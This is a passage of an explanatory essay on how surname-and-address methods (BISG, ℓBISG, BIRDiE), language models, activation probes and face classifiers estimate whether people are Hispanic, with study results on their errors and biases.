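When a surname is less distinctive, the address can decide the result. For a person named Williams in Washington, the estimated probabilities are 81 percent Black, 14 percent White and 0.9 percent Hispanic. In East Los Angeles, where 97.1 percent of residents were Hispanic in 2010, the same person would have about an 81 percent probability of being Hispanic, if everyone who isn't Hispanic is treated as a single group. An auditor using these estimates would probably classify a Black family named Williams that moved there as Hispanic.

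BISG gives a Black Dominican named Garcia who lives in Washington a 90 percent chance of being Hispanic and a 2 percent chance of being Black. For a Black Panamanian named Williams who also lives there, the figures are 0.9 percent and 81 percent. Both people are Hispanic and Black, but BISG can't produce that answer for either of them.

The surname table causes this. In *Demographic Aspects of Surnames from Census 2000*, Word, Coleman and colleagues counted anyone who answered Hispanic as Hispanic, whatever their race, as most civil rights reporting does. The Black column therefore excludes Black Hispanics. The Dominican's 2 percent is the chance that he is Black and not Hispanic, so it doesn't indicate whether he is Afro-Latino. Since the columns must add up to 100 percent, stronger evidence that someone is Hispanic lowers the estimate in the Black column.

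A Filipino named Garcia in Washington gets the same figures as the Dominican: a 90 percent probability of being Hispanic and a 2 percent probability of being Asian or Pacific Islander. If she moves to a Filipino neighbourhood that is 60 percent Asian, 30 percent White and 10 percent Hispanic, the formula still gives her a 74 percent probability of being Hispanic and only a 23 percent probability of being Asian.

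The formula uses the national figure of 110 Garcias per 100,000 Asians and Pacific Islanders, which averages Filipinos with Chinese, Korean and Indian Americans, very few of whom have the name. The true figure would be much higher in a Filipino neighbourhood. The error arises because the method only works by assuming that surname and place are independent within a group, and here they are not.

When a Mexican American woman in Washington named Garcia marries a man named Smith and takes his name, her estimated chance of being Hispanic falls from 90 percent to 1.3 percent. The method now gives a 61 percent chance that she is Black and a 33 percent chance that she is White. The estimate moves the other way for a non-Hispanic woman named Smith who marries a Garcia and takes his name, though neither woman's answer to the census question may have changed.

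Surname changes at marriage also affect the estimates for people who keep their names. Because the surname table includes married women, it slightly understates the probability that a man named Garcia is Hispanic. In 1990 it gave 91.0 percent instead of 94.5 percent.

### Who gets misclassified

In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) mainly studied language models that classify names directly, and used BISG for comparison. He sampled 10,000 voters each from Florida and North Carolina, with 2,500 from each of four groups per state, and assigned each voter to the group with the highest BISG probability. The table shows how often that group matched the race voters reported when they registered.

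| Voter's own answer | Florida | North Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 88.8% | 77.0% |
| White | 86.8% | 85.0% |
| Black | 48.8% | 53.1% |
| Asian | 48.5% | 60.5% |

Dasanaike used the racial and ethnic make-up of each voter's county. Smaller areas would probably improve the estimates, especially for Black voters, many of whom share surnames with White voters. Even with county data, BISG works well for Hispanics in Florida, but it works noticeably worse in North Carolina, so a company shouldn't rely on an accuracy figure from one state for an audit in another.

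American Indians do not appear in this test, and surnames are almost useless for identifying them. Among the thousand most common surnames in 2000, Lowery had the largest American Indian share, at 4.4 percent, according to Word and colleagues. Barajas had the largest Hispanic share, at 96 percent. A rule that assigns each person to the most likely group will hardly ever classify anyone as American Indian, except in places where much of the population is American Indian.

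According to Dasanaike's summary, Argyle and Barber (2024) found that BISG's errors also correlate with people's social and economic position. BISG is most likely to misclassify members of minorities as White when they live in wealthy, educated and politically active neighbourhoods.

The name Silva shows how this can happen. In the 1990 sample, 60 percent of people named Silva were Hispanic, compared with 10.7 percent of the whole sample. From these figures, Bayes' rule gives a Silva about a 20 percent chance of being Hispanic in a suburb where 2 percent of residents are Hispanic, and about a 95 percent chance in a neighbourhood where 60 percent are. Both estimates may be fair for the Silvas in such places as a group. But a Hispanic lawyer named Silva in the suburb is labelled White, while a Hispanic cleaner named Silva in the other neighbourhood is labelled Hispanic, so the people labelled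 Hispanic are poorer on average than Hispanics as a whole.

According to Dasanaike's summary, Greengard and Gelman (2025) showed that surnames and places are related within racial groups, contrary to the independence assumption, and that ignoring this biases the estimates for smaller populations within those groups. They correct for this by adjusting the estimates with voter files, which record where each surname occurs.

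The problem arises for Hispanics because the category includes several peoples who settled in different places. A surname common among Cubans may be rare among Hispanics nationally but frequent among those in Miami. BISG then underestimates how likely someone in Miami with that name is to be Hispanic. The error would be tiny for a common name like Garcia, but it could be large for a name that many non-Hispanics share.

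*ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) measured how badly the assumption fails on average by comparing names across counties in Florida and North Carolina. Within a racial group, differences between counties accounted for at most 0.61 percent of the variation in names beyond what chance would produce. That is reassuring for statewide totals, but much less so for someone like the Filipino named Garcia, whose group is too small to affect the average. Chasalow and colleagues also found that estimates for most groups get worse as the assumption fails more badly.

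### Why hard labels distort an audit

BISG produces probabilities, but many users label each person with the most likely group. Chasalow and colleagues show that this biases comparisons between groups even when every probability is correct.

Suppose a lender rejects 30 percent of Hispanic applicants and 20 percent of other applicants, a gap of 10 percentage points. An auditor doesn't know who is Hispanic and relies on hard labels. Of the applicants labelled Hispanic, 20 percent are not Hispanic, and of those labelled non-Hispanic, 10 percent are Hispanic.

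The people labelled Hispanic are thus a mixture. The lender rejects 30 percent of four-fifths of them and 20 percent of the rest, which makes 28 percent overall. By the same reasoning it rejects 21 percent of the people labelled non-Hispanic. The auditor sees a gap of 7 points instead of 10. The general rule for two groups in one place is:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − error rate in one label − error rate in the other)

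With error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the measured gap is 70 percent of the true one. Each error rate in this formula is the share of people given a label who don't belong under it. Dasanaike's accuracy figures are instead based on the shares of Hispanics and non-Hispanics whom the method mislabels, so an auditor can't put them into the formula.

Collecting more data does not remove the bias. With a million applicants instead of a thousand, the auditor would measure the 7-point gap more precisely and be more confident in the wrong number. The bias would disappear only if the labels were perfect or the true gap were zero.

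The rule assumes that once a person's group and town are known, the name has no further connection with the outcome. This might be true for a lender that relies on credit histories. It would not be true for a loan officer who is suspicious of Spanish surnames, because he might reject a Filipino named Garcia and approve a Hispanic woman named Smith. The difference in approval rates between people with and without Spanish surnames could then be larger than the difference between people who do and don't identify as Hispanic. An auditor who suspects this kind of discrimination should study surnames directly, because the officer is reacting to them.

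The shrinking also applies within a single place, but when an auditor pools several places, hard labels can make a gap look larger. In an invented example, two towns have 1,000 applicants each. In the poorer town, 800 applicants are Hispanic, and the lender approves 50 percent of both Hispanic and other applicants. In the richer town, 200 are Hispanic, and the lender approves 80 percent of both groups. Overall, it approves 56 percent of Hispanic applicants and 74 percent of the others, a gap of 18 points.

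Now suppose the surnames are so uninformative that every label depends on the address alone. Every applicant in the poorer town is labeled Hispanic, every applicant in the richer town is labeled non-Hispanic, and the measured gap grows to 30 points. This is an extreme version of the pattern Argyle and Barber describe. An auditor therefore can't assume that a gap measured with hard labels is a cautious estimate.

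Assigning each person a hard label, meaning the single most likely group, makes even simple head counts wrong. If 100 voters each have a 60 percent chance of being White and a 40 percent chance of being Black, this method counts 100 White voters and no Black voters. Adding up the probabilities gives an estimate of 60 White and 40 Black voters.

Chasalow and colleagues measured this effect on Florida's voter file. When they used BISG with the make-up of each voter's census block, hard labels put the White share of the electorate 5.8 percentage points too high and the Black share 2.2 points too low. Averaging the probabilities instead put the White share 1.4 points and the Black share 0.8 points too low. The average error over five categories fell from 2.3 points to 1.0.

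Averaging probabilities works for counting Hispanics but is not enough to compare how a lender treats Hispanics and non-Hispanics. Auditors often calculate a rejection rate for Hispanics by weighting each applicant by the probability of being Hispanic. If every applicant in a town has a 70 percent probability, the weighted rejection rates for Hispanics and non-Hispanics are the same, so the auditor finds no gap even if the lender rejected Hispanics more often.

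BIRDiE, a newer method that Chasalow and colleagues use, avoids this by comparing people with different surnames. In the town where the lender rejects 30 percent of Hispanics and 20 percent of others, it will reject about 29 percent of people whose surnames are 90 percent Hispanic and about 21 percent of people whose surnames are 10 percent Hispanic. The rejection rate rises by 8 points as the Hispanic share rises by 80 points, so extending the line from zero to 100 percent Hispanic gives the true gap of 10 points. This sketch leaves out most of the statistics, and the method requires calibrated probabilities and an outcome that doesn't depend on the name itself.

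### Replacing the surname table with lists of names

BISG needs a table of how common each surname is in each group, and few countries have one. Chasalow and colleagues propose a method, ℓBISG (the ℓ stands for "list-powered"), that starts instead from lists of typical surnames for each group. Anyone who knows the group could write such a list, but the researchers had Google's language model Gemini 3.0 Flash generate surnames and kept 1,000 per group.

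A program compares surnames with these surname lists instead of using the lists to decide who is Hispanic, as the Census Bureau did with its old ones. It represents each surname as a set of numbers, with similar numbers for similar names, and estimates how closely the surname resembles those on each list. If Hernandez is on the Hispanic list, Fernandez will score highly for that list even if it is missing from it. The program then groups surnames with similar scores.

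The method estimates how common a cluster of surnames is in each group by comparing places. Suppose a cluster covers 6 percent of voters in a county that is 10 percent Hispanic, and 26 percent of voters in a county that is 50 percent Hispanic. The only rates that fit both counties are 51 percent of Hispanic voters and 1 percent of all other voters. With thousands of places, the method finds the best fit instead of an exact one. These estimates replace the surname table in the BISG formula, and the rest of the calculation is the same.

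In 1980, the bureau's researchers also used geography to work out which surnames were Spanish. They classified each name as Spanish or not, whereas ℓBISG estimates a probability for each person.

Using clusters also lets ℓBISG make a weaker independence assumption. If Hispanics in one county tend to have Mexican surnames and those in another tend to have Cuban ones, the assumption behind ordinary BISG fails. The assumption behind ℓBISG can still hold, as long as both kinds of surname are in the same cluster and that cluster is equally common among Hispanics in the two counties.

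The language model's list of Hispanic surnames was about as good as one the researchers built from the census table. Each list covered half of Florida's Hispanic voters, and about four in five voters with a listed surname were Hispanic. The model's list of Asian surnames was much worse. Only 17 percent of Florida voters with a surname on it were Asian, compared with 64 percent for the census-based list. The model's list included Lee, but most Floridians named Lee are White or Black.

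With the language model's lists, ℓBISG nearly matched ordinary BISG at identifying Hispanic voters in Florida, but BISG did better in North Carolina. ℓBISG's typical error was 1.4 percentage points larger than BISG's in estimating the share of Hispanic voters in each North Carolina county who were registered Democrats. Neither method's probabilities were well calibrated for Hispanics or Asians, which is a problem for audits that use probabilities in place of labels.

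The new method could in principle separate groups that the census surname table merges, such as Mexicans and Cubans, or Black and White Hispanics. It can also estimate how many members of each smaller group live in each place when those numbers are unknown, but only if nobody in one group has a surname on another group's list. When Chasalow and colleagues tried this on the 1900 census, only 19 percent of the people with a surname on their Chinese list were Chinese. The condition would be even harder to meet for Mexicans, Cubans and Dominicans, because they share so many surnames.

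The 2020 census asked about race and Hispanic origin separately, so counts of Afro-Latinos by place exist. Their surnames are less useful for identifying them, because a Dominican named Garcia shares his with a million other Hispanics, and a Panamanian named Williams shares his with hundreds of thousands of Black Americans who are not Hispanic. An estimate that either man is both Hispanic and Black would depend almost entirely on where he lives.

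## What language models infer from names and conversation

BISG depends on tables that the Census Bureau compiled from people's answers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, are trained on text that includes books, news and web pages that mention people by name alongside their nationality, religion or ethnicity. A model can therefore label a name as Hispanic without those tables or specific training for the task. It can also draw similar conclusions from the way a person writes.

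### Names in the voter files

For his January 2026 paper, Dasanaike also gave language models the full name and county of each of the 20,000 Florida and North Carolina voters he used to test BISG. He asked the models to label each voter White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or Other. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash matched the voter's recorded group 83.8 percent of the time in Florida and 83.5 percent in North Carolina. BISG's rates were 68.2 and 68.9 percent.

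Most of that 15-point lead came from giving the model more information than BISG, which had received only surnames. In October, *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) added a fairer benchmark, a version of BISG that also uses first and middle names.

| Information used | Gemini, Florida | BISG, Florida | Gemini, North Carolina | BISG, North Carolina |
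|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname only | 69.7% | n/a | 68.3% | n/a |
| Surname and county | 76.0% | 68.2% | 74.3% | 68.9% |
| Full name only | 82.8% | n/a | 82.3% | n/a |
| Full name and county | 83.8% | 78.0% | 83.5% | 78.4% |

When Gemini and BISG get the same information, Gemini leads by 5 to 8 points. The lead might be even smaller in ordinary use, where BISG gets the make-up of a census tract or block instead of a whole county. When Dasanaike gave Gemini a ZIP code instead of a county for 300 Florida voters, its results did not improve.

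The table also shows how much a first name adds. A Mexican American woman who has taken the surname Smith may still have the first name Guadalupe, which both a language model and the extended BISG can use as a further clue.

Gemini's result does not hold for language models in general. Dasanaike tested 35 models on 2,000 voters each from Florida, North Carolina, Alabama and South Carolina. Thirty beat ordinary BISG in all four states. When every model ran at its lowest reasoning setting, only Gemini 3.8 Flash beat the version of BISG that also uses first and middle names in all four. Newer models were not reliably better, and more reasoning sometimes made models much less accurate. With high reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini labelled 91 percent of the voters White, though only a quarter of them were, and its accuracy fell from 73 to 33 percent.

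### Most of the gain is not for Hispanic voters

Overall accuracy hides large differences between groups. The next table gives each method's recall, the share of voters in a group whom it labels correctly. Both methods used full names and counties.

| Voter's recorded group | Gemini, Florida | BISG, Florida | Gemini, North Carolina | BISG, North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 92.3% | 93.1% | 84.9% | 81.2% |
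| White | 88.4% | 91.5% | 84.4% | 92.9% |
| Black | 81.7% | 67.0% | 80.0% | 65.2% |
| Asian | 72.8% | 60.4% | 84.5% | 74.4% |

Gemini does better than BISG overall because it does better on Black and Asian voters. For Hispanic voters, it does slightly worse than BISG in Florida and somewhat better in North Carolina. Someone who only needs to identify Hispanic people from names and addresses gains little by switching to Gemini, and loses the probabilities that make BISG useful for audits, because Gemini returns only a label. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, does return probabilities, but in Florida they were less well calibrated than BISG's.

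Recall also doesn't count the people whom a method wrongly labels Hispanic. Dasanaike's other published scores imply that Gemini mislabelled about 2 percent of the non-Hispanic voters in the North Carolina sample this way. That error rate matters little in a sample that is one-quarter Hispanic, but it matters more where Hispanic voters are a smaller share. If 400 of every 10,000 voters in a state were Hispanic, Gemini would, at the same error rates, correctly label about 340 of them and wrongly label about 190 other people, so more than a third of those labelled Hispanic would not be. The real share could be lower, because Dasanaike's balanced sample has a much higher proportion of Asian voters than the state does, and some of them, such as Filipinos, have Spanish surnames.

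Language models have a clearer advantage with rare surnames. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) reports that 10 to 12 percent of Hispanic voters in these two states have surnames missing from the Census Bureau's 2020 table, compared with 6 to 11 percent of White voters. Ordinary BISG can use only the address for these people. Among the 2,288 voters in Dasanaike's samples whose surnames were missing from the 2010 table, Gemini labelled 86.5 percent correctly and BISG 42.9 percent.

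The same advantage is possible without a chatbot. Dasanaike and Imai trained a small network on the surnames in the census table to estimate probabilities for unlisted surnames from their resemblance to listed ones. This consistently improved BISG for voters with unlisted surnames. A second network, trained on full names from the voter files of four other Southern states, improved it much more, particularly for Hispanic and Asian voters. Adding first names to BISG also produced much of the improvement. For Hispanic voters, it nearly closed the gap in performance between people with listed and unlisted surnames.

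### Recognising names or remembering voters

North Carolina publishes its voter file online, and the file includes race. A language model's training data might have included a voter's name and race together, in which case the experiment would measure memorization and provide only weak evidence about names that are not in the file.

Dasanaike checked this in several ways. Alabama and South Carolina have never posted their voter files online, yet most models beat ordinary BISG there. He also compared 400 North Carolinians who first registered in 2025, after Gemini's training data had been collected, with 400 who had registered by 2010. Gemini labelled 81.8 percent of the new voters correctly and 84.5 percent of the earlier ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

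For a third check, he shuffled names within each group, for example by combining one Hispanic voter's first and middle names with another's surname. The resulting full names did not appear in the voter files. Gemini was at least as accurate on them as on real names, scoring 84.2 percent versus 83.2 percent in Florida and 84.5 percent versus 82.0 percent in North Carolina.

The shuffled names may be a little easier to classify than real ones. A Hispanic man with an English surname may well have an English first name too, and shuffling can turn a Kevin Miller into a José Miller. This effect could offset a small loss of accuracy from removing real names. Even so, the three checks together make it very unlikely that memory of individual voters explains the results.

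### What counts as a correct label

The two states ask about Hispanic origin differently, so a "correct" label means something slightly different in each. The Florida Division of Elections' *Florida Voter Registration Application Instructions and Form* (2024) has one item, headed "Race/ethnicity (choose one)." Its boxes include Hispanic, "Black, not of Hispanic Origin," "White, not of Hispanic Origin" and Multi-Racial. Florida law asks for the race or ethnicity "that best describes the applicant," according to eBenchbook's *Uniform statewide voter registration application*, from an online collection of state election laws.

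The North Carolina State Board of Elections' *North Carolina Voter Registration Application* (2025) instead has separate items for ethnicity and race, much like the census, and voters may skip both. A Black Dominican in Charlotte can mark both Hispanic/Latino and African American/Black, but in Miami he has to pick one box, and the wording of the Black option excludes Hispanic people.

To place the man from Charlotte in one of four groups, a researcher needs a rule for merging his two answers. If Hispanic origin overrides race, "Hispanic" is the correct label for him and "Black" is an error. If race overrides Hispanic origin, the reverse is true. Under either rule, a label that describes him accurately can count as a mistake.

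The form may also help explain why both methods identify a smaller share of Hispanic voters in North Carolina than in Florida. A man named Miller with a Mexican grandmother might mark both Hispanic and White in North Carolina, but in Florida he might decide that White describes him best. North Carolina's Hispanic group would then include more people whose names don't suggest Hispanic origin. But the states' Hispanic populations also differ, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

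Not every entry in North Carolina's file comes from this two-part form. Residents can also register with the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's national form, *Form EAC-NVRA-1 Voter Registration Form*, which lists Hispanic beside Black and White and asks for one choice. The commission instructs North Carolinians to fill in the box but says officials will not reject an application that leaves it blank. When applicants leave something blank, state law requires county boards to make "a diligent effort" to complete it. A board might ask the voter, but the file may contain some answers that voters did not give themselves. Older entries come from whatever form was in use when the person registered.

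These complications probably affect a small share of voters. They matter most for Afro-Latinos and people of partly Hispanic descent, whose labels depend most on how someone asked.

### The prompt allows one answer

Dasanaike's standard prompt tells the model to act as an expert in American names, return "ONLY one of these categories" and give no explanation. A model that follows these instructions cannot answer "Hispanic and Black" or "I can't tell." It can answer "Other," but the sample contains nobody from that group, so "Other" is always wrong.

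When he tried six versions of the prompt on 2,000 Florida voters, Gemini's accuracy stayed between 77.2 and 80.8 percent. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 74.9 percent with the standard prompt to 7.2 percent with a minimal prompt containing little more than the name and location. It fell because GPT-4o gave a response that was not one of the five labels for 1,842 of the voters, and the scoring counted each as an error, not because the model had become worse at telling names apart. Across the models, such responses included refusals to classify a voter and names of groups that were not on the list.

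Dasanaike sensibly advises researchers to state the allowed categories, but this means the model gives each person a single label partly because of the instructions. With a looser prompt, the same model might have declined to label someone or described them in more detail. Choosing a prompt is like choosing a census form, except that the person being described never sees the options.

The available categories can also hide people whose names match the majority's. Dasanaike asked Gemini to classify Costa Rican voters by ethnic group. It labeled 0.2 percent of them Indigenous, compared with 2.4 percent of the population in the census. In Chile, its labels put the Mapuche, an Indigenous people, at 4.0 percent instead of 9.9. Centuries of Spanish rule gave many Indigenous families Spanish names, and Indigenous Latinos in the United States have the same kinds of names. A better model would not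 solve this if the names do not contain the information.

### Wealthier neighbourhoods

The January paper reported that language models reduce BISG's tendency to label minorities in wealthy neighbourhoods as White, because the models do not have to rely on a neighbourhood's racial make-up. The October paper shows that the improvement is mainly for Black voters. Gemini roughly halved the relationship between neighbourhood income and the mislabelling of Black voters in North Carolina, Alabama and South Carolina.

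Using Gemini instead of BISG made little difference for Hispanic voters. In Florida, each additional $10,000 of median income in a voter's ZIP code area raised the odds that BISG would label a Hispanic voter White by about 11 percent, compared with about 9 percent for Gemini. Gemini did slightly worse on education. Each 10-point increase in the share of residents with a bachelor's degree raised the odds by about 22 percent, compared with 18 percent for BISG.

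Dasanaike's explanation is that Hispanic voters with White-sounding names tend to live in wealthier neighbourhoods. Ignoring the address doesn't help, because the name itself is related to income. Families who have been in the country longer, or have married outside the group, may be both better off and less likely to have recognisably Spanish names.

Such errors can badly distort a comparison between groups. In the Florida sample, Hispanic voters were 10.5 percentage points more likely than White voters to be registered Democrats. Gemini identified more than nine in ten of those Hispanic voters, yet the gap was only 0.8 points when its labels replaced the voters' own answers. In North Carolina, using the labels reduced the gap from 17.9 points to 10.4.

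### What ordinary writing gives away

A language model can use any clue that someone can put into words. When Dasanaike added party registration to the names and counties of 300 Florida voters, Gemini's accuracy rose from 84.7 to 86.7 percent. The gain is only six people and could be chance, but the example shows a difference from BISG, which would need a new table for each new kind of information. In a chat, the clues can include a holiday, a recipe, a turn of phrase or the name of a home town.

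The best-known early demonstration that language models can infer personal facts from what people write is *Beyond Memorization*, a 2023 paper by Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich. They collected posts by 520 Reddit users and asked language models to infer eight facts about each user, including age, income, location and place of birth. GPT-4's first answer was right about 85 percent of the time. In one example, the writer never names their city but complains about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn," a manoeuvre closely associated with Melbourne.

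Human readers supplied the reference answers by studying the same users' posts. The study therefore counted a model's answer as right when it agreed with a careful reader's, and it could include only facts that such a reader could find. It did not test ethnicity, and the closest attribute it tested was place of birth, which is a poor substitute for Hispanic origin because most Hispanic Americans were born in the United States.

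An older study, *User-Level Race and Ethnicity Predictors from Twitter Text* (2018), compared people's writing with their own answers. Daniel Preoţiuc-Pietro and Lyle Ungar surveyed Twitter users about their race and ethnicity, then trained classifiers to recognise the four largest groups, including Latinos, from the users' posts. Given one member of a group and one non-member, the best classifier ranked the member higher about 88 percent of the time. Ordinary writing therefore contains information about ethnicity, but ranking two people is much easier than labelling one, and the classifiers were trained on users who had already stated their ethnicity.

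More recent research examines whether such clues affect a chatbot's responses even when nobody has asked it to guess the user's demographics. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that signs of race, gender and age in users' wording influenced models' responses on subjects from medicine to salaries. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) examines what people talk about rather than how they write.

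A model can change its response without having classified its user. If someone writes partly in Spanish, for example, the model may respond to the Spanish words directly without representing the writer as Hispanic. Researchers have to examine the model's internal representations to determine whether it has classified the user.

### Reading a chatbot's picture of its user

A language model produces thousands of numbers, called its internal activity, at each step of processing a conversation. Researchers can record these numbers for many conversations in which the user's group is known, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the group from them. If the probe also predicts the group accurately in new conversations, the model's activity contains information about the group.

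That still doesn't show that the information affects the model's replies. To test this, researchers shift the activity in the direction the probe associates with a group and check whether the reply changes.

Yida Chen and colleagues built a tool on this principle, described in the 2024 paper *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They trained probes on a version of Meta's Llama 2 to estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A panel beside the chat showed the estimates and updated them during the conversation. If an estimate was wrong or unwelcome, the user could change it, and the software would push the model's internal activity towards the new value. This changed the replies, which is good evidence that the model was using something like the probed information.

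Nineteen people tried the dashboard. They generally valued seeing the estimates, which helped some of them notice biased replies, and they felt more in control of the chatbot. The study was small and tested only one model, and its probes were trained on conversations in which language models played the users. A model asked to play a low-income user may produce a caricature, so a probe trained on such conversations may partly measure how closely a real person fits a stereotype.

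The dashboard did not include ethnicity. Probes for ethnicity exist, but their results depend heavily on the categories researchers choose. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) trained probes on three open models, using statements about minority groups from a dataset built for toxic-language research. They merged the labels "Latino" and "Mexican" into one class and put it beside Asian, Black and Native American. The probes identified the group in about 75 percent of cases. In Mistral's model, the words most closely linked to the Latino class included Mexico, Salvador, Colombia and Chile.

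Hu and colleagues also used hospital notes, which they sorted into White, Black and Asian, with no Hispanic class. Some notes stated a patient's race, and others gave only indirect signs of background, such as a country of origin or the need for a Spanish interpreter. For the indirect notes, the words linked to the Black class included Cuba and Brazil in Mistral's model and Dominican in Meta's. Without a Hispanic class, the probe could only link these Caribbean and Latin American words to a race.

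As in BISG, the probabilities from these probes must add up to one, so an Afro-Latino person can't score highly as both Latino and Black. Researchers could avoid this by training separate probes for Hispanic origin and race, as in the two-question format. Anyone adding ethnicity to a dashboard like Chen's would also have to choose between combined and separate probes, and users would see the effect of that choice.

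The experiments are also limited as evidence about chatbots, because both collections contain text about other people, and a model may represent the person a sentence describes differently from the person typing it. The experiments do show that removing the information would be difficult. When Hu and colleagues reversed the activity of the individual units most closely tied to a group, some biased predictions changed, but much of the bias remained. The information was spread across many parts of the model.

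### How such an estimate differs from a census answer

Suppose that Guadalupe Hernández, the student who wants help with her college application, pastes a draft essay into a chatbot. On a census form, she could decide how to answer the question about Hispanic origin or leave it blank. She gets no such question from the chatbot, but her name and the essay may be enough to shift its internal activity. She sees only the reply unless she has something like Chen's dashboard.

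A probe also gives its estimate as a number that can rise or fall with every message, whereas a census form records yes or no. The number may not be a calibrated probability, so a score of 0.8 for "Hispanic" should not be taken to mean that 80 percent of users with that score would say they are Hispanic unless someone has checked the scores against users' own answers.

A census answer stands for ten years, but a single sentence from a user can change what a model infers about her ethnicity. If Guadalupe mentions that her parents came from Manila, that is a good reason for the model to stop treating her surname as a sign of Hispanic origin. The correction may not work, though. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), Vera Neplenbroek and colleagues put stereotypical clues into artificial conversations and found that models inferred users' demographic groups from them. For some groups, the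 inference persisted even after the user had stated a different identity. The researchers could largely correct this by using a probe to push the model's internal activity towards the stated identity, which ordinary users cannot do.

The text in a chat may not be about the person typing. A teacher might paste in a pupil's essay, or a grandson might ask about his grandmother's prescription. A model can then combine clues about the teacher and the pupil in the same estimate. Census answers often come from someone else in the household too, but the form has a separate space for each person, so it is clear whom an answer describes.

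## Faces, and the difference between self-identified and perceived identity

A photograph gives an AI system another way to guess whether someone is Hispanic. Photographs rarely come labeled with how the person identifies, so developers training a classifier often pay strangers to look at each face and choose a race for it. The classifier then learns to predict what the strangers chose.

### How FairFace got its labels

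Kärkkäinen and Joo built the widely used *FairFace* collection (2019) because the faces in existing collections were overwhelmingly White. It contains 108,501 faces, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They aimed for similar numbers in seven groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino.

Kärkkäinen and Joo took their starting list of races from the Census Bureau and added Latino, although the bureau asks about Hispanic origin separately. They knew that others often treat Latino as an ethnicity, but wrote that "we consider Latino a race, which can be judged from the facial appearance." Each face gets only one label, so a Black Dominican has to be labeled either Black or Latino. They also dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found very few examples, so an Indigenous Guatemalan has to be labeled Latino or placed in another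 remaining category.

Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks, labelled the race of the person in each photograph. If at least two chose the same race, Kärkkäinen and Joo treated it as correct. If all three differed, they had three more workers label the photograph and discarded it if those three did not agree either. They then trained a model on the labels, ran it on the same photographs and rechecked by hand wherever the model and the label differed, but they never asked the people in the photographs their race.

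Kärkkäinen and Joo tested the classifier on about 21,000 new faces from Twitter, news outlets and pictures of protests. Paid workers had again labelled the faces. On average, the classifier agreed with the workers on 92.8 percent of White faces, 81.5 percent of Black faces and 24.7 percent of Latino faces. Random guessing among the seven groups would agree with them about 14 percent of the time.

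More training data did not improve accuracy on Latino faces. A version trained on only 9,000 photographs scored 28.1 percent, slightly better than the full version, while the extra data raised accuracy on Middle Eastern faces from 54.4 to 74.2 percent. The photographs were clear enough to read, since the full version matched the workers' judgement of gender for 97.1 percent of the same Latino faces. The problem is more likely the category itself, because Latin Americans have Indigenous, European, African and Asian ancestors in widely varying proportions, and there may be no common appearance for a classifier to learn.

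### Newer models and human raters

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, have improved on this but not solved it. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) showed several small open models about 2,000 FairFace photographs and asked them to pick one of the seven groups for each. They first cropped the photographs closely around the face, then repeated the test with some background left in.

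| Model | Latino, face only | Latino, with background | White, face only | White, with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 | 50.0% | 53.5% | 82.0% | 79.9% |
| Dream-VL | 43.0% | 52.5% | 79.2% | 78.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 24.3% | 51.8% | 79.6% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 21.1% | 39.1% | 86.6% | 84.2% |

These models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the table is a poor guide to what a leading system could do. The background more than doubled LLaVA's score on Latino faces, probably because a street or shop front is evidence of the photo's location. A photo of a Mexican American in an Ohio office would not contain that clue.

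Some of the errors come from the models themselves. One model, LaViDa-Dream, labelled 63 percent of Latino faces East Asian. Another model with the same training procedure and image-processing component most often labelled them Indian. Atabuzzaman and Thomas argue that ambiguous faces can't explain why two such similar models make different errors.

But people disagree about these faces too. In a small study for *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), human raters matched the given label for 96 percent of Asian faces, 97 percent of Black faces and 89 percent of White faces, but they labeled Latino faces Middle Eastern about as often as Latino. For *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) had people label AI-generated faces. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they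 would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa for the Hispanic label was only 0.46. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they used to label the full set, labeled some faces Hispanic that people had labeled White.

A classifier can still score very well. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, a 2025 audit of a large image collection, describes one that scored 0.91 to 0.92 out of 1 on Latino faces. Its training and test labels both recorded perceived race and came from the same labelling process. The score therefore shows that the classifier learned that process, including any stereotypes in it, but not how often the people in the pictures would call themselves Latino.

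### Local officials, by picture and by name

Lee and Velez (2025), in *Measuring Descriptive Representation at Scale*, predicted the race of more than 16,000 American mayors and city councillors from the census surname table, from pictures, and from the two together. For the pictures, they searched the web for each official's name, took five results and ran them through a classifier trained on FairFace. They then trained a simple statistical model on 70 percent of the officials to combine the surname and picture probabilities. The table shows the share of the remaining officials whom each method put in the wrong group.

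| Officials | Surname | Pictures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 13.6% | 90.9% | 14.2% |
| Black | 90.4% | 42.8% | 37.0% |
| Asian | 33.1% | 28.5% | 27.7% |
| White | 3.5% | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| All | 18.1% | 18.8% | 11.2% |

Combining pictures with surnames is the most accurate method overall because pictures identify many Black officials whose surnames do not indicate their race. Using pictures alone, the classifier labeled 83 percent of Hispanic officials White, and adding pictures to surnames barely changed the error for this group.

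The 90.9 percent figure doesn't quite measure how well software classifies Hispanic faces, because some of the faces belonged to people other than the officials. For privacy and convenience, Lee and Velez used whatever faces a search for each official's name returned instead of the officials' own photographs.

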